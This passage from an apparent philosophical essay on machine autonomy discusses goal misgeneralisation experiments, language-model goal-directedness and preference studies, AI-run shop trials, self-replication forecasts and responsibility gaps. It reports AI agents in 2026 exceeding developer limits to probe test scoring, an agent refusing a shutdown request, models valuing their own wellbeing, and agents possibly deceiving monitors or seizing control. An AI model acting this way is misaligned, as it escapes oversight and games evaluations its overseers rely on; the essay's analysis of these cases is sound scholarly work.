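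Above all, these agents choose their goals by a rule they don't choose. The robot arm can give up stacking cubes, but it can't decide that learning progress is not worth pursuing. Dennis imagines a similar machine, which makes paper clips only until there are enough and then switches to something else that benefits humanity. She expects Totschnig to say that it isn't fully autonomous, because its highest goal never changes. She isn't sure he would be right, since the machine could be so flexible that many people would call it fully autonomous.

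A person's choices may also depend on dispositions she never chose. But like the baker, she can ask whether her aims are worth having, while the robot arm has no way to assess whether learning progress is a worthwhile aim.

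## Goals that training produces without anyone choosing them

Researchers gave the robot arm its rule of pursuing learning progress, so its highest goal came from people even though it picked its own exercises. Most trained networks contain no such rule. Designers decide what earns a reward, but nobody writes down what the network should pursue after training. If a network ends up pursuing something its designers never chose, that casts doubt on the second premise, that a machine's purposes come from the people who make and use it.

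### One reward, several goals

Rewards in training depend on what a machine does, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a learning controller in the greenhouse has a camera and a temperature sensor, and the owner scores the state of the plants each evening. Throughout training, the plants do well on exactly the days when the sensor stays near 22 °C. Training might produce a controller that tends to keep the plants healthy, or one that tends to keep the sensor at 22 °C. Both would get the same score every evening, so scoring can't select between them. They behave differently only once someone moves the sensor next to the heater, and the second controller keeps the sensor at 22 °C while the plants freeze.

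*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies failures of this kind. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a trained agent earns little reward in a new situation because it still acts skilfully but apparently pursues something other than what its training rewarded. An agent that loses its skill in the new situation has failed in a different way.

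Goal misgeneralisation also differs from the failure in Wiener's bottle factory, where the owner specified the wrong score and the machine did very well on it. In goal misgeneralisation, the machine can do badly even when the score is exactly what the designer wanted.

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary but not sufficient conditions for this. The training has to be varied enough for the agent to learn a real skill, or it may only memorise a sequence of moves. There also has to be a *proxy*, something that is correlated with the reward during training but not later. Whether the agent learns the proxy depends on what its network learns most easily. A proxy may be easier to detect than the real target, or the agent may encounter it more often.

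They compare such proxies to food and love, which people care about more than the number of descendants that evolution selected for.

### The coin at the end of the level

Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent with the coin in random places. The agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

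"Get the coin" and "go right" had both earned 10 points in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

The agent still picks up some coins, because a coin may lie on its way. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study, trained an agent on 100,000 levels and found that it got the moved coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by calculating how often an agent would hit the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than such an agent would, so the coin may have had a slight effect on it.

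When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result from a repeat of the experiment in which the training coins were spread over the last fifth of each level. That agent could then cope with coins anywhere. *CoinRun* also describes an agent that kept learning in the changed levels, without receiving any reward there, and went back for coins that the standard agent missed.

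So designers can often prevent an unwanted goal once they know which proxy to look for, but they did not choose the goal when it did arise. They chose where to put the coin and did not want an agent that ran to the right.

### Means that outlive their end

Nobody gave the agent the goal of running right, so it seems to be an unsupplied purpose in the changed levels, where the coin is elsewhere. Samuel could try to call it a subsidiary intention, since running right was how the agent got the coin in training, but running past the coin doesn't help the agent get it.

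Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments is an even bigger problem for Samuel's view. The agent moved through a maze with keys and chests. It got a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so a spare key was always worth having. The researchers then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it had already collected.

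The agent first collected keys as a means to opening chests, just as Samuel would have said, but it kept collecting them when they no longer served that end. People do this too, as when someone who saved for her retirement can't bring herself to spend any of it.

A defender of the second premise can say that these are habits and that calling them goals overstates what the agent has. To test whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the end wall or simply going right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went through and kept going all 114 times it reached the wall. But the training method also used a second network, the *critic*, which estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. Its estimates were highest just beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The part that chose the moves and the critic had therefore learned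 different proxies. This makes it harder to say what goal the agent as a whole had, though it clearly wasn't to get the coin.

### Whether the behaviour would change if its effects did

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a stricter test, defining agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy (their way of choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

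In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares, one on its left and one on its right. It slides in the direction it chooses with a probability of 0.75, and in the opposite direction otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9, and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. If the experimenters then change the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will switch to left. If it keeps choosing right, it probably wasn't choosing right to get the cheese.

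The greenhouse controller with the swapped wiring fails this test, while Ashby's homeostat arguably passes. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room. The thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. They conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent.

They say the same about most systems trained by reward. The training process is an agent by this definition, but the trained network usually isn't, because it is frozen after training and won't adapt to new consequences. They write that "simple forms of agents" often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

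This gives the defender of the second premise a good reply. If the whole training process counts as the agent, the agent does adapt to where the coin is, as the experiment with 2% of the levels showed. Its goal is the reward for coins, which people supplied. Running right is then a by-product of training in levels that happened to be too similar.

But after training, people use the agent with the tendency that training left in it, which is to go right. This tendency gets the agent to the end of levels with different layouts, so it is a goal in the same sense as the greenhouse controller's 22 °C. Someone watching the trained agent would predict its movements much better by assuming that it is trying to go right than that it is trying to reach the coin.

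Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any test could settle such questions objectively. A mouse that runs towards cheese might be after that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and we could keep refining these descriptions. They also argue that a mouse in a maze without cheese has no best route, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness reflects how well a formal model fits a system.

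No experiment picks out a single description of a goal, but experiments can rule some descriptions out. The permeable wall ruled out "stop at the wall", and moving the coin ruled out "get the coin", even if nobody can say whether the remaining goal is better described as going right or getting away from the left.

### How fully language models pursue the goal they are given

CoinRun agents were small networks that learned one game. There is more evidence about whether language models pursue the goals in their instructions than about goals nobody gave them.

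Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate how hard a model tries from how able it is. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and its towers actually average 17.1 cm. The model gains 2.1 cm of a possible 3 cm over random choice, so its score is 2.1/3 = 0.7. A score of 1 means the model does as well as it can, even if that isn't very well.

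To estimate what a model could do, the researchers tested it on the separate parts of a task and then simulated how well it would do if it combined them fully. When a task involved measuring blocks, each measurement had a typical error of a tenth of the block's height, so averaging four measurements of a 10 cm block would reduce the typical error from 1 cm to 0.5 cm. A model that measures carefully when that is the whole task knows how to do it, so careless measuring in a larger task suggests that it isn't using its full ability.

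Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Each model did each task and part-task 30 times, with three, four and five blocks. Most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" reduced the shortfall but did not eliminate it.

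These models are well out of date, and stacking a few blocks is a narrow test. But the models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something about the model and not just the task.

The tests covered only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which could discourage careful measuring. A model that skimps on measurements might therefore be following a goal from its training at the expense of the one in the prompt, and an observer would find this hard to distinguish from the model having a goal of its own.

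Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found something closer to the keys in Langosco and colleagues' maze. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, move through small grids towards a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

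They then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. It made the best available move 97.2% of the time, but 75% of its other moves took it towards the key. In another grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs, and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

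No one had rewarded the model for keys in these grids. It may have learned from text and games that keys are worth having, though the experiment doesn't show where the attraction came from. The attraction was weak and rarely stopped the model from reaching its goal, so it is better evidence of a bias than of a competing purpose.

Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of where the model and its goal were, and the model's moves broadly agreed with this map. Such evidence is useful because behaviour alone can mislead. A model may have the right goal but fail because it lacks the ability, and a model with the wrong goal may behave well because doing so serves that goal for the moment.

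### Preferences nobody asked for

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues make the strongest claim that language models have values of their own. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 models and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B".

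They then checked whether the answers were consistent. If a model prefers a parrot to a bicycle and a bicycle to a kettle, it should prefer a parrot to a kettle. If it prefers the kettle to the parrot instead, its preferences form a cycle. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three options. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%.

The researchers also gave each outcome a *utility*, a number for how much the model favours it, with some random variation. The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

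P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is the size of its variation, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) curve. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variations are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. These numbers predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

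No developer is likely to have wanted some of these preferences. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, made choices that implied it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The model may deny having such preferences when asked directly.

How much this shows depends partly on the wording of the questions. Mazeika and colleagues accept that answers vary with framing, so they asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the results. A model that always answered "A" would then seem indifferent, with 50% for each outcome. This is a sensible precaution against one kind of bias, but the average could also hide an unstable answer. They report that larger models were more consistent across versions of a question. Even so, a preference that appeared under one description of an outcome but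 not another would be hard to call a purpose. The method also forces a choice where a model might otherwise decline, and it records what models say they would choose, which doesn't show that they would make any effort to bring the outcome about.

*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which uses the same method, still describes whether AI systems have values as a matter of debate.

The preferences of different models also became more alike as the models grew. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models learn from much of the same text. If so, people did supply the preferences, in the way they supplied the models' grammar. But the people who wrote the text weren't setting goals for a machine, and no one had to want the result. The second premise then holds only in a weaker form, in which a machine's purpose can come from people without anyone having intended it for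 the machine.

An accident of training can give a machine a goal that belongs to no one, including the machine. The CoinRun agent, for example, can't endorse going right and has no stake in whether it does.

### Sub-goals that escape control

People can also lose control of a machine that is serving exactly the goal they gave it. *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper (Chai and Railton, 2025, updated July 2026), explains why useful agents will have sub-goals nobody specified. Solving a problem requires finding the steps as well as knowing the desired result, and a person often can't list the steps in advance. A driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every turn. An agent asked to buy a cinema ticket may look up showings, read reviews and consider the user's tastes without anyone telling it to.

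According to Chai and Railton, people still set most of the final goals, and agents are free mostly in choosing sub-goals and plans. But that freedom also lets an agent plan to prevent people from interfering, to deceive those who monitor it, or to divert resources to itself. These are the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. They fit Samuel's description of subsidiary intentions, though he would have been wrong to find that reassuring. Chai and Railton add that agency does not require goals to come from outside, since people and animals revise their final goals as well as their plans.

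In 2026, AI agents being tested at more than one company acted outside the limits their developers had set. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated one group and reported in August that the agents seemed to have acted mainly to understand how the test scored them, not to steal the answers.

The most natural reading is that the agents escaped their makers' control to meet a standard their makers had set. People had built the scoring, and earlier training had presumably rewarded the agents for scoring well, so learning how the scoring worked would have been a way to score well. If so, their behaviour was unforeseen and unwanted, but it is not evidence that they had a purpose people had not given them.

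The keys and chests make it hard to dismiss another possibility, that training left the agents with a tendency to investigate scoring whether or not it improves their scores. METR's finding doesn't settle this, because it concerns what seemed to move the agents on one occasion. One could test it by giving similar agents a task in a secure simulation, fixing their score in advance and making sure they know that nothing they do can change it. If they lost interest in the scoring, they had probably been investigating it to get a higher score, but if they went on, their behaviour would look more like the pursuit of useless keys.

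## Whether machines could keep themselves running without people

The AI agents that went beyond their developers' limits in 2026 still ran on computers that people had built, powered and repaired. To be materially independent, a machine that escaped human control would also need energy, spare parts, new chips and repairs that it could produce itself, buy or trade for. The greenhouse controller needs only a little electricity and an occasional new sensor, but a large language model needs data centres and the power stations and chip factories that supply them.

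### Butler's clover and bumblebees

In *Erewhon* (1872), the English novelist Samuel Butler described a country whose people had destroyed most of their machines. A treatise called "The Book of the Machines" had persuaded them that machines were evolving and might one day rule. Its fictional author responds to the objection that machines can't reproduce because people have to make them. Red clover can't reproduce without bumblebees, he argues, yet nobody says clover has no reproductive system. He adds that very few creatures directly produce their own kind. A butterfly, for example, lays an egg, which becomes a caterpillar and then a chrysalis before there is another butterfly. He grants that machines have only "the germ of a true reproductive system at present", but thinks this could change quickly.

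He didn't think this dependence would keep machines subordinate. People build more of the machines that serve them best, and the better a machine serves them, the harder it is to live without it. Many people already spent their lives tending machines, and he thought humanity would die out within weeks if it lost every tool and all knowledge of how to make more.

Hossaini's contrast between bacteria and viruses supports Butler. Bacteria process energy for themselves, while a virus is inert outside a living cell and can reproduce only inside one. Today's machines are more like viruses in this respect. But the smallpox virus depended completely on people and still killed them in enormous numbers.

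Butler's comparison with bees is weaker in one way, because a company can stop making a product at any time, while bees can't decide to stop pollinating clover. But he had in mind a whole society giving up machines that its hospitals and food supply depend on, which is much harder. Even so, his argument is about control, and machines could spread through people without having purposes of their own, just as clover spreads without planning to.

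### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a complete copy of itself. Such a machine seems to need a description of itself, but if the description is part of the machine, it would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever.

His design avoids this with four components:

- The *constructor*, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from parts in its surroundings.
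- The *copier*, B, duplicates a description without interpreting it.
- The *controller*, C, runs the constructor and then the copier, puts the new description into the new machine, and releases it.
- The *description*, φ(A + B + C), contains instructions for building the other three.

The constructor first follows the description to build a new A, B and C. The copier then duplicates the description, and the controller adds the duplicate to the new machine. There are now two complete machines, and each can repeat the process:

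A + B + C + φ(A + B + C) → two copies of A + B + C + φ(A + B + C)

The machine uses the description once as instructions and once as something to copy, so the description doesn't need to include a description of itself. Cells also use DNA in both ways, although biologists established this only later. If someone adds instructions for another device, F, the machine will also build F, and its descendants will inherit the longer description. A machine can therefore produce something more complicated than the original.

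Von Neumann's design shows that machine self-reproduction involves no logical contradiction. But he assumed that the machine would find ready-made parts around it. He acknowledged that this left out half the problem, perhaps the more important half.

### The parts a factory cannot make

In a 1980 NASA summer study, a team imagined landing about 100 tonnes of equipment on the Moon to set up a factory. Robots would mine the soil, other machines would extract materials and make parts, and solar panels would provide power. The factory would build a copy of itself in about a year, and then both would build more.

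The team didn't expect the factory to make all its own parts. *Parts closure* is the share it can make, measured here by weight. A 100-tonne factory with 96% closure makes 96 tonnes of each copy and imports the other 4. If every factory builds one copy per round, the number of factories doubles each round, so one factory becomes 1,024 after ten rounds. The 1,023 copies need 4,092 tonnes of imports, whereas sending them from Earth fully built would mean launching 102,300 tonnes.

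Closure of 96% therefore saves a lot of transport, but it doesn't make the factories independent. If imports stop with 40 tonnes in store, the factories can build only ten more copies. The existing ones will run only until a part they can't replace wears out.

Engineers call the imported items "vitamin parts", after the substances that a body needs in small amounts but can't make. They tend to be light but hard to produce, such as chips and precision bearings. A chip may weigh only a few grams, but a 100-tonne factory can't run without one in its control system.

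Adding a machine to make the missing part can also lower closure. Suppose 1 of the 4 imported tonnes consists of chips, and the designers add a 200-tonne chip plant to make them. Each copy of the factory must now include a chip plant. If the factory can make 90% of that plant, it must import the other 20 tonnes. Total imports rise from 4 tonnes to 23, and closure falls from 96% to about 92%. A plant this heavy is plausible, since a single machine for printing the most advanced chips weighs well over 100 tonnes.

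Designers could use cruder chips that are easier to make. These might be enough for a mining robot, but probably not for a large AI model. A machine could also buy the parts it can't make, as people do, if it had money and a seller, human or machine.

### Remote help for cars and robots

Waymo's taxis carry passengers without a driver, so they have a good deal of operational independence. But when a car encounters something confusing, it can send a question to a remote worker, such as whether a lane is closed, and then continue driving itself. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo reported that its cars got through thousands of junctions without working lights, but they sent so many requests for confirmation at once that some had to wait for an answer, which added to the traffic jams.

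Household robots may need more help. The company 1X began taking orders for its humanoid robot Neo in October 2025 and said a remote employee could guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned.

A self-driving car has limited operational independence because it sometimes needs a worker to answer a query from its software. It also lacks material independence because it needs people to clean, charge and repair it, and better driving software won't replace them. In early 2026 Waymo was paying delivery couriers in Atlanta to shut car doors that passengers had left open, because the cars couldn't close them.

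### A language model runs a shop

Machines would need to earn money to buy what they can't make. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small test of this from 2025. For about a month, the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model's instructions were to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

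The model, called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers through the office messaging system. It could search the web and keep notes. Employees of Andon Labs, which ran the trial with Anthropic, restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. After an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers were getting the staff discount, Claudius announced that it would end discounts, then brought them back within days. It also said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer.

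Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported a second phase that December. The researchers used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including records of customers and item costs. They also made it check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which was among the most useful changes. The business grew to three cities, and weekly losses became rare.

The shop still depended on people. Claudius couldn't make payments itself, so it had to check with a person before each purchase. It was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until an employee explained that a 1958 US law bans such deals. The researchers had to take back control after it announced that an employee had been elected chief executive, a job they had given to another AI agent. Anthropic concluded that the agents needed "a great deal of human support", both for physical work and to get them out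 of trouble.

Andon Labs then tried a larger experiment, with a shop. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), its founders took a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop at $7,500 a month. They gave Luna, an agent based on Claude, $100,000 and a credit card and told it to run the business. They said they wanted to find out what such agents could and couldn't do, not to build a chain of shops. blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes the company as saying that Luna needed human staff, so Luna advertised the jobs and interviewed applicants by phone. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that Andon Labs legally employs the workers and guarantees their pay.

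A shop run by an AI called Luna was down $62,000 after four months, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. If all of that came from the original $100,000, the remainder would last less than three more months at the same rate. Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. One of the three employees said she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things, and that an AI boss with no humans wouldn't work. Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after a reminder of the rules, because it had forgotten the policy it wrote (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

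Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. Willison (2026) writes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, is more impressed by the original vending machine. Lichtenberg quotes him saying, a year after it started, that he doubted humans could run it much better. He admits that agents do best in simple businesses. A refrigerator of snacks suits a model well because most of the work is choosing, pricing and ordering, while a café also involves preparing food and dealing with city officials.

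These trials tested management more than self-support. Even a shop with a steady profit would have to cover its computing, electricity and repairs to be self-supporting, and it would still be buying them from people. During a demonstration for journalists, another Andon Labs agent refused a request to shut itself down and hand control to a human. Refusing to shut down doesn't secure a power supply, and it is weak evidence of any wish to keep running, since the agent also turned down a forged letter and requests for firearms and may simply have been refusing people without authority.

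### Mindell on the people behind autonomous machines

David Mindell, an engineer and historian of technology at MIT, argued in his 2015 book *Our Robots, Ourselves* that full autonomy is a myth. He studied machines used in the deep sea, in aircraft, in war and on Mars. In these settings, automation changed what people did and where they did it, but it didn't remove them. Drone pilots, for instance, sit in a ground station, and scientists on Earth plan the work of a Mars rover.

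He gave two main reasons. Designers build their own assumptions and plans into a machine, so human decisions shape what it does even when nobody is at the controls. And a machine is useful only if it brings people something they want, such as data or a passenger, so it has to reconnect with them eventually.

The first reason concerns how the machine began, and a machine designed by people could later stop needing them to supply it. The second reason explains why nobody would pay for a machine with no ties to people, but not why such a machine couldn't run.

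Events since 2015 have partly supported Mindell. He was sceptical of Google's plan for cars that would never need a driver, but Waymo, which grew out of that project, now runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Some of the human work has moved to remote support centres, much as he would have predicted. But one remote worker can help many cars, so the human work per journey can keep falling, and Mindell's cases don't show that it must stay above zero.

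### Forecasts of self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without people (*Self-sufficient AI*, 2026). The definition includes the chips the systems run on and the power plants, factories and robots that support them. Her test, given in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, is whether the systems could keep making copies of themselves if every human suddenly died.

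The systems would have to repair their power supply and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would need to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. They would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran out and protect themselves from dangers such as geomagnetic storms. In effect, they would need 100% parts closure for a whole industrial economy, meaning they could make every part it uses. Even systems that could run a power station might fail if people were still running all the power stations when humanity died out.

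In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three milestones for machines in any industry. *Adequacy* comes when machines can produce something without people, however slowly. *Parity* comes when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people. *Supremacy* comes when removing the people would increase output, as it already does in chess. Farming hasn't reached even adequacy, because although yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, they would fall to zero without people.

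In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, disagree about when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

Lee argues that robots still lack anything like the human hand, and that a robot whose elbow motor fails every week won't replace a body that works for decades. Six years earlier, he had expected small delivery robots to spread everywhere because the hardware worked well. They have spread much more slowly, and he suspects that repairs and thin profits are partly to blame. He also points to *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that workers have but nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor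 industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this know-how because automating such work is profitable, and that more capable systems could learn much of the rest by experiment. She thinks robots are held back more by their software than by their bodies. She also considers a route that doesn't depend on robots, in which very advanced AI designs tiny self-copying machines based on biology.

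The number of robots matters too, and Lee has 100 million to a billion in mind. Cotra believes that makers now produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years and would pass 100 million only in the fourteenth. On those assumptions, Cotra's date would require production to grow faster, fewer robots to be enough, or another route to self-sufficiency.

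They also disagree about the last small share of the work. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems. If machines took over 99% of the work of 50 million people, the rest would still occupy 500,000. Lee expects the real number to be higher because the remaining tasks are scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for one task in a hundred, somebody still has to be there. As with vitamin parts, 99% of the work may be of little use without the other 1%.

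Neither forecast is based on much data, and both writers would change their minds if robots improved much faster or more slowly than they expect. Lee's objections about repairs and scattered tasks seem the harder ones to overcome in ten years, since doing so would take physical equipment in many places as well as better software.

Software can copy itself much more easily than a factory can. The UK AI Security Institute has found that AI models are improving quickly at tasks relevant to self-replication, such as obtaining computing power, but it cautions that success in simplified tests doesn't show that models could replicate themselves under real conditions. Like von Neumann's machine, a model that copied itself onto rented computers would still rely on parts that were already there.

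Cotra also thinks AI systems might take control of the world while they still need people for important physical work, which is close to what Butler feared. Lee accepts that an AI model could in theory run a society by giving people instructions through earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

### Power grids and farms

People aren't materially independent either. The human body can't make vitamin C, and someone who lives in a city depends on farms, waterworks and a power grid that she couldn't run. As Cotra's farming example shows, most people also depend on machines for their food. People don't usually take this dependence to mean that their purposes belong to the makers of farm machinery.

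A defender of the argument for dependence could reply that a person's body, unlike a machine, maintains itself as long as the person has food. On the biological account, that difference determines whether a machine has purposes of its own. But if a machine does have its own purposes, it wouldn't lose them by needing people for upkeep, just as the patient in intensive care doesn't lose theirs by depending on others.

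Dependence can still give a supplier power. If the only flour merchant in town tells a baker to stop making rye bread, she may have to obey, but she hasn't adopted the merchant's aim and will probably go back to rye when she finds another supplier. A machine that gets all its electricity, chips and repairs from one company is in a weaker position because it has no other supplier to turn to. The company can usually also retrain the machine or rewrite its instructions. That access to the machine's goals threatens its independence of purpose much more than its need for electricity does.

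## What follows for responsibility and moral status

People often conclude from the argument for dependence that if a machine's goals are ours, we must answer for whatever it does.

This inference needs a further premise, that whoever supplies a goal is responsible for everything others do to reach it. Everyday cases count against that. If a passenger asks a taxi driver to hurry, and the driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, we mainly blame the driver, even though the passenger supplied the goal. People can also be responsible for behaviour whose goal they never supplied. A dog's owner, for example, may have to pay for a bite even though the dog's anger was its own.

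The taxi driver can take the blame because he knew the law and could have waited. A machine is a harder case because it may choose the route as the driver did, yet be unable to answer for that choice.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher and former programmer Andreas Matthias argues that learning machines create cases in which nobody can justly take responsibility. He starts from the idea that responsibility requires control. A person has control if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives based on them.

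The operating instructions for an ordinary machine pass control from the manufacturer to the operator by telling her what the machine will do. Even a candle has unwritten instructions. If someone burns her house down while using a candle normally, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

After it leaves the factory, a learning machine can change the rules it acts on. Matthias describes a program that controls 16 lifts in a 90-floor office tower and learns from the traffic. During a week-long conference on floor 34, the program might learn to keep idle lifts waiting there, and have to unlearn this afterwards. It learns by trial and error, so it will sometimes leave people waiting. Such an error needn't mean that a programmer made a mistake, and a programmer who prevented all errors would also prevent the learning.

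Programmers lose control by degrees. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find a fault and correct it, but one who trains a neural network can only test what it does, not read what it has learned. If the network keeps learning in use, the test results go out of date. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a *responsibility gap*.

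### The galloping pet

One of his examples imagines a more advanced version of AIBO, a robot dog that Sony began selling in 1999. This version can change its gait to improve its overall performance, and it learns that galloping saves battery power by reducing friction with the floor. One day it gallops through a flat, runs into a small child and injures him. The robot was pursuing a goal that people had given it, but in a way nobody had foreseen.

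On the simple inference, the manufacturer is responsible because the goal was the manufacturer's. Matthias asks why that should be so. The manufacturer couldn't predict the gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy. If neither had enough control, it would be unjust to blame either. When an accident is nobody's fault, he says, society bears the cost, for example through taxes or insurance.

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is. Blame usually requires some fault, but the law can require compensation without fault, as it often does for harm caused by dangerous animals.

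A manufacturer can also foresee a kind of accident without foreseeing any particular one. Suppose it sells 10,000 robot dogs, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone in a year. It should expect about ten injuries a year, even though it can't tell who will be hurt. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't guarantee that a machine won't go wrong. But they give the company good reason to limit the robot's speed near people and to set aside money for injuries. Even if nobody is to blame for the gallop itself, the company can be to blame for selling a robot that could develop new gaits around children.

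Matthias comes close to this when he says a lift manufacturer might be responsible for failing to warn buyers of the dangers, though he calls that a different point. According to The Irish Times (2023), he later said closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

In *Can artificial agents act?*, Striano is unconvinced that makers are to blame for everything a machine does after training. By that reasoning, he says, his parents and teachers would be responsible for the article he was writing. This is a fair objection to blaming makers for consequences they could not have foreseen. But Striano's parents and teachers could leave that responsibility to him because he grew into someone able to accept it. The robot dog can't accept responsibility, so its makers are more like the parents of a toddler.

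### Users, designers and artefacts

Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, argue that people and technology act together. They distinguish *causal agency*, which an alarm clock has when it wakes someone, from *intentional agency*, which only people have. They then describe *triadic agency*, in which a user who wants a result gives a designer the task of achieving it, the designer creates an artefact, and the artefact helps bring the result about. "User" here means whoever commissions the artefact, who may not be the person who operates it.

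Their main example is the Volkswagen emissions fraud. In 2015 US regulators discovered that software in the company's diesel cars could detect an emissions test, turning on the pollution controls during the test and turning them off on the road, where emissions could reach 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen's managers were the users, its engineers were the designers and the software was the artefact. The fraud needed all three, but only the people had intentions, so only they could be responsible. The managers said the engineers had made the decision, but the managers had set the goals for performance and emissions and created a culture in which engineers were afraid to report failure.

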